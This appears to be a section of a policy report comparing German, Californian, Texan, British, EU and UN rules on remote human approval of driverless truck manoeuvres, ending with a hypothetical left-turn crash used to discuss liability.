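German law requires a remote human to approve certain manoeuvres, but not an ordinary turn across traffic, because the vehicle is supposed to manage that by itself. American, British and EU rules mostly settle who is responsible for a driverless vehicle and let the company decide whether a human approves manoeuvres.

### Germany's duty to release a manoeuvre

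The German rules date from 2021, when the government introduced a bill in the Bundestag to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular service within approved operating areas. They are in sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909), which parliament last amended in May 2026. Every driverless vehicle must have technical supervision, which the Act defines as a natural person who can switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres.

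The duty to release a manoeuvre applies in two situations. In the first, the vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, for example by crossing a solid line to get round a broken-down van. It must then bring itself to a minimal risk condition, propose manoeuvres for continuing, and send the supervisor the data needed to decide. In the second, another impairment stops the system from handling the driving task. The supervisor may then specify a manoeuvre, which the vehicle carries out itself.

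The supervisor must release a manoeuvre as soon as the vehicle displays it, provided the data allow a proper assessment and the manoeuvre wouldn't endanger road safety. A supervisor therefore can't leave a truck stranded by withholding approval out of general caution, and mustn't approve a manoeuvre based on a frozen picture.

The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and enter a minimal risk condition. The Act doesn't expressly extend this duty to manoeuvres that the vehicle proposed and the supervisor released, but excluding them would be odd, since the vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system anyway.

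This is request-and-confirm, but only for a truck that can't continue on its own. It is mostly what this report calls release from a stop. The Act doesn't require a human to check a plan that the truck was ready to carry out.

### Why the duty doesn't reach an ordinary turn

The implementing ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), makes the vehicle responsible for handling junctions. The vehicle must recognise when it has to give way and handle the situation without endangering or obstructing whoever has priority. It must also keep a calculated time to collision of more than three seconds, unless the manufacturer justifies a different value with a documented safety assessment.

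A developer would have a weak case for calling a truck's poor judgement of gaps one of the Act's "other impairments" so that a supervisor could approve its turns. An impairment interferes with a system that normally copes, and a junction on the truck's daily route doesn't do that. In addition, the authority may approve an operating area only if the vehicle can handle the driving task there by itself. A company could add its own confirmation step as an extra safeguard, but not to make up for a truck that can't turn safely.

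A long vehicle needs a large gap in traffic to meet the three-second rule. The ordinance doesn't specify at which point in the turn to measure the three seconds. Measuring them only as the truck sets off would make no sense, because the truck would then block a car that had priority. If an oncoming car must still be three seconds away when the trailer leaves the car's lane, the loaded truck in the earlier example, which took 10.4 seconds to clear two oncoming lanes, would need a gap of 13.4 seconds, or 335 metres with traffic at 25 m/s. The Texas road-design value for the same turn is 8.2 seconds.

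The ordinance also requires the vehicle to recognise police officers' signals, roadworks and stopped vehicles that it has to change lanes to avoid. A remote human can help most in these situations. In Germany, the operator can still help when the truck fails to cope, but the manufacturer can't design the truck to rely on that help every time it meets a police officer.

### Who may give the approval

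A technical supervisor must have a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. They must also complete training from the vehicle's manufacturer, hold a driving licence for that class of vehicle, and have no more than three points on their driving record.

With the vehicle keeper's consent, the supervising engineer can let helpers answer requests if they have at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The helpers must train with the manufacturer at least once a year and take a practical test that includes simulated faults. Anyone who releases manoeuvres needs a licence for the vehicle's class. Aurora's specialists in Texas and Pittsburgh need only an ordinary licence, which would not qualify them to release a heavy truck's manoeuvres in Germany.

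In its 2026 position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten*, the German digital industry association Bitkom asks lawmakers to let a company, rather than a named individual, serve as technical supervision. Bitkom argues that an organisation with clearly assigned roles could serve a growing fleet more easily. This is plausible, and the change would also direct attention to the employer when staffing or a badly worded question causes a mistake. But it might leave no individual feeling responsible for judging the manoeuvre, so the law would still have to specify who answers each question.

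The ordinance is stricter about restarting after a minimal risk condition. The supervisor must first investigate what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary, and document the result. A vehicle without conventional controls, such as Einride's cabless truck, can leave the minimal risk condition only when the supervisor instructs it to. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, the company must remove it at once and investigate afterwards.

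This affects staffing. In the earlier example of 30 trucks, one operator spent 45 seconds on each request and was busy for 45 minutes of every hour. If one request in ten followed a minimal risk condition and took five minutes to investigate, the average would rise to 70.5 seconds. The operator would then have more than 70 minutes of work every hour, which is too much for one person.

In trials, technical supervision must also be on site and watch the vehicle throughout, which may explain the escort car in Edermünde.

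### The German rules on lost connections and remote driving

The Act requires a radio link that is sufficiently stable and protected against intruders, but does not set a maximum delay in milliseconds. If the link breaks, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. The Act defines this as a stop in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on, so a truck that loses contact halfway through a turn can clear the junction before stopping.

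Dead spots on the open road are harder to deal with, because the safest course there is usually to keep going. But in Germany the keeper must prove that a supervisor can switch off the driving function and release manoeuvres at any time within the operating area. The authority must withdraw its approval if the keeper can no longer guarantee this. Neither the Act nor the main part of the ordinance specifies how many seconds without a signal count as a broken link. A company would need to agree a figure with the authority, or choose a route with good coverage throughout.

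Germany regulates remote driving in a separate ordinance, which took effect in December 2025. The November 2024 draft, published by the European Commission (2024), covers vehicles that a person steers from a control station outside the vehicle. It leaves the Act's rules on automated and autonomous driving unchanged, so it doesn't give technical supervisors the right to drive. Under the ordinance that covers technical supervisors, a person outside the vehicle may control it manually only at walking pace and from no more than 6 metres away. Anyone driving it manually at a higher speed must sit in it.

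### California admits heavy trucks

California banned driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more until its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), heavy trucks must complete 500,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before entering commercial service. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that 200,000 of the million miles must be in California. A truck could cover most of that distance on motorways, so the total is weak evidence of how well it handles left turns.

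The rules treat remote assistants and remote drivers differently. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a remote assistant gives information or advice when the vehicle "encounters a situation it cannot manage", and can also give it new goals. A remote driver performs part or all of the dynamic driving task in real time. That task includes planning manoeuvres, as it does in SAE's definition.

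An operator who approves turns isn't clearly a remote driver or a remote assistant. An operator who watches the oncoming traffic and says "go now" is arguably performing part of the driving task in real time, which would make them a remote driver, while one who tells a stuck truck that it may go when clear looks like an assistant. But if the truck could have managed the turn alone, the operator doesn't meet the definition of an assistant. The broader term "remote operations support" covers any remote human function that supports the vehicle on the road, and would include anyone who approves turns remotely.

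California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department took its definitions from SAE after the industry complained that the department's earlier wording didn't match industry standards. SAE's categories distinguish steering from advice well, but they weren't designed for a human who can veto a turn.

The classification may affect which permit and training the operator needs. An earlier draft required both remote drivers and remote assistants to hold the right class of licence for the vehicle, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, supported individual permits for both roles and wanted the staff to be available to police investigating a crash. The final rules set licensing, permit and training requirements for remote staff, according to the department's announcement.

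California asks for information that most companies didn't give Senator Markey. A manufacturer that wants to test or deploy without a driver must submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case must state what triggers a request for remote assistance, how long responses take, what data the assistant sees, and the average and maximum latency. It must also describe how the manufacturer tested whether operations remain robust under those delays. The definition of a safety case sets no maximum delay, so the department has to judge each company's evidence.

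Heavy trucks may use local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between places such as depots, customers' sites and charging stations. This keeps them off many residential streets, but they may still have to make an unprotected turn at a warehouse gate.

The rules may not last in this form. Covington reported in May 2026 that the California Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had promised legal action, and that leading state and federal politicians wanted to overturn the rules.

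### Other American rules

Texas has a simpler rule. Its 2017 law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, whether or not the owner is on board. In 2025 Texas created an authorisation programme that adds state oversight of commercial driverless vehicles. A company can therefore use remote approvals in Texas, but the 2017 law doesn't make a remote adviser the operator.

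The federal government has regulated truck drivers for decades on the assumption that they sit in the cab. In a 2023 consultation, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) asked how far the rules on working hours, drug testing and medical fitness should apply to a remote assistant who isn't expected to take over the driving. There is a good argument for limiting working hours, because a tired assistant who approves turns could affect safety as much as a tired driver at the same junction. There is a weaker case for requiring a medical examination designed for someone who handles a heavy vehicle.

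### European rules outside Germany

Sweden's 2017 trial ordinance requires a physical driver but allows that person to be outside the vehicle. The Swedish Transport Agency grants permits for individual trials and can attach conditions, so it could require operators to confirm manoeuvres in one company's trial but not in another's.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a licensed operator responsible for journeys with nobody in charge on board. The government has aimed to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody controls it or monitors it "with a view to immediate intervention". A truck probably still meets this condition when a remote operator answers a question about the exit road. If the operator has to watch the gap and stop the truck when a car appears, the truck may not meet the condition, and the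 turn would then no longer count as self-driving.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. It allows a "remote intervention operator" if the manufacturer's safety concept includes one, but this person must not drive, and the automated system must keep performing the driving task. The German Act accepts an approval under this regulation in place of a German operating permit, though the truck still needs an approved operating area.

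A UN working party completed a draft global regulation on automated driving in January 2026 and submitted it for a vote planned for June. UN vehicle regulations cover the approval of vehicles, not who is liable after a crash.

The table compares the regimes. Its entries for damages describe the usual starting point, but contracts and the facts of a crash can change the result.

| Regime | Who counts as the driver? | Must a human approve anything? | What must the link do? | Who answers for a wrong approval? |
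|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Nobody, while the system drives | Yes, when the truck can't lawfully or technically go on alone | Be stable and secure; its loss triggers a minimal risk condition | The keeper and its insurer first; then whoever was at fault |
| California | A person in physical control outside autonomous mode; remote drivers have their own category | The definitions allow approval but don't demand it | Meet the latency claims in the safety case | The manufacturer for traffic violations; courts decide on damages |
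| Texas | The system's owner, for traffic law | Not under the 2017 law | No latency figure in the 2017 law | The owner for traffic violations; courts decide on damages |
| US federal agencies | Truck rules assume a human; the 2023 consultation left remote assistants open | No general duty | No federal standard for safe delay, according to Markey's office | Mostly a matter for state law |
| Sweden (trials) | A physical driver, on board or outside | Depends on the permit | Depends on the permit | Traffic insurance pays the victim first |
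| United Kingdom | Nobody on board; a licensed operator runs the journey | Not under the 2024 Act itself | Left to detailed rules and authorisation | The insurer first, which can recover from those at fault |
| EU 2022/1426 | The system performs the driving task | Only if the manufacturer's safety concept says so | Assessed with the safety concept | National law |
| UN draft | National law | National law or the manufacturer's design | Assessed when authorities approve the vehicle | National law |

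### The industry's 2023 best practice

American developers also have a voluntary standard, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's 2023 best practice, which Aurora follows. Under it, remote assistants only advise. Because the truck never depends on a remote person to brake or steer, its automated system can keep driving if the connection fails.

A regulator can't fine a company for departing from the best practice unless the law imposes the same requirement. The best practice distinguishes advice from driving but doesn't specify how often the advice must be right. Waymo had passed its audit against the industry's definition before its agent gave the wrong answer in Austin.

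Request-and-confirm only partly fits the best practice. The truck can treat the operator's approval as advice and wait if its sensors detect a problem. But a refusal has to be binding, so a company that promises the public a human check on every left turn can't describe the operator as only an adviser. German law avoids this difficulty by calling the decision a release.

### An approved turn that ends in a crash

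Suppose a loaded truck in Germany is waiting to turn left across two oncoming lanes. Its company requires a remote operator's approval at this junction as an extra safeguard. The operator checks that the exit road has room for the trailer and approves the turn, leaving the truck to choose the gap. An oncoming car is 225 metres away, travelling at 25 m/s, and will arrive in 9 seconds. The truck's software estimates the car's speed at 20 m/s and calculates that it will arrive in just over 11 seconds. The truck needs 10.4 seconds to clear the lanes, so it sets off, and the car hits the trailer.

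German law makes a vehicle's keeper liable for harm caused by its operation, regardless of fault, and the keeper's compulsory insurance pays. An injured driver can therefore claim compensation without proving who made the mistake. Fault matters more afterwards, when the insurer tries to recover the money from somebody else.

The manufacturer seems to face the greatest risk of liability. It had to declare that the vehicle meets the Act's requirements, which include handling junctions by itself. It could defend itself by showing that the car was speeding or that the keeper had neglected a sensor. New EU product liability rules expressly treat software as a product, but they apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

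The insurer could correctly argue that the operator also caused the crash, because a refusal would have prevented it, but this doesn't prove negligence. The operator was asked about the exit road and answered correctly. On a high-definition camera with a 60-degree view, the car would have been about 13 pixels wide, too small for anyone to judge its speed. It would be unreasonable to blame the operator for missing something that the company had assigned to the software and that the screen couldn't show.

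The answer changes if the operator's task was to say "go now", because the operator then chose the gap and may share the blame for choosing badly. But a company that asks operators to judge speeds from 13 pixels, over a connection whose delay uses up part of the gap, has designed a task they are likely to fail. That is hard to reconcile with the keeper's obligation to ensure that the supervisor performs their duties.

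The operator would be much more clearly at fault if a van had hidden one of the oncoming lanes and the company's instructions were to refuse in that case. A court might still ask how many requests the operator had answered that day, and whether "approve" was already selected on the screen. An employer is usually liable for an employee's carelessness at work, so the injured driver would seldom need to claim against the operator personally.

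The outcome of a claim after a crash depends heavily on the records. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper must store the number and times of manoeuvres the operator approved, the connection's latency and bandwidth, and the commands sent to the vehicle. Claimants can demand the data they need. The list doesn't mention the video on the operator's screen, but without that video nobody can tell what the operator could see. A company that wants to defend its operator should therefore save it as well.

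In California, police can send a notice of the alleged traffic violation to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond. The notice doesn't settle who pays for the injuries. How blame is divided may matter little to the injured driver if one company built the software, owns the truck and employs the operator, but it matters a great deal when a haulage firm runs trucks on another company's software. Their contract should state whether the operator's approval covers the gap, the exit road or both, because after a crash each company will have a reason to say the other was responsible for watching the car.
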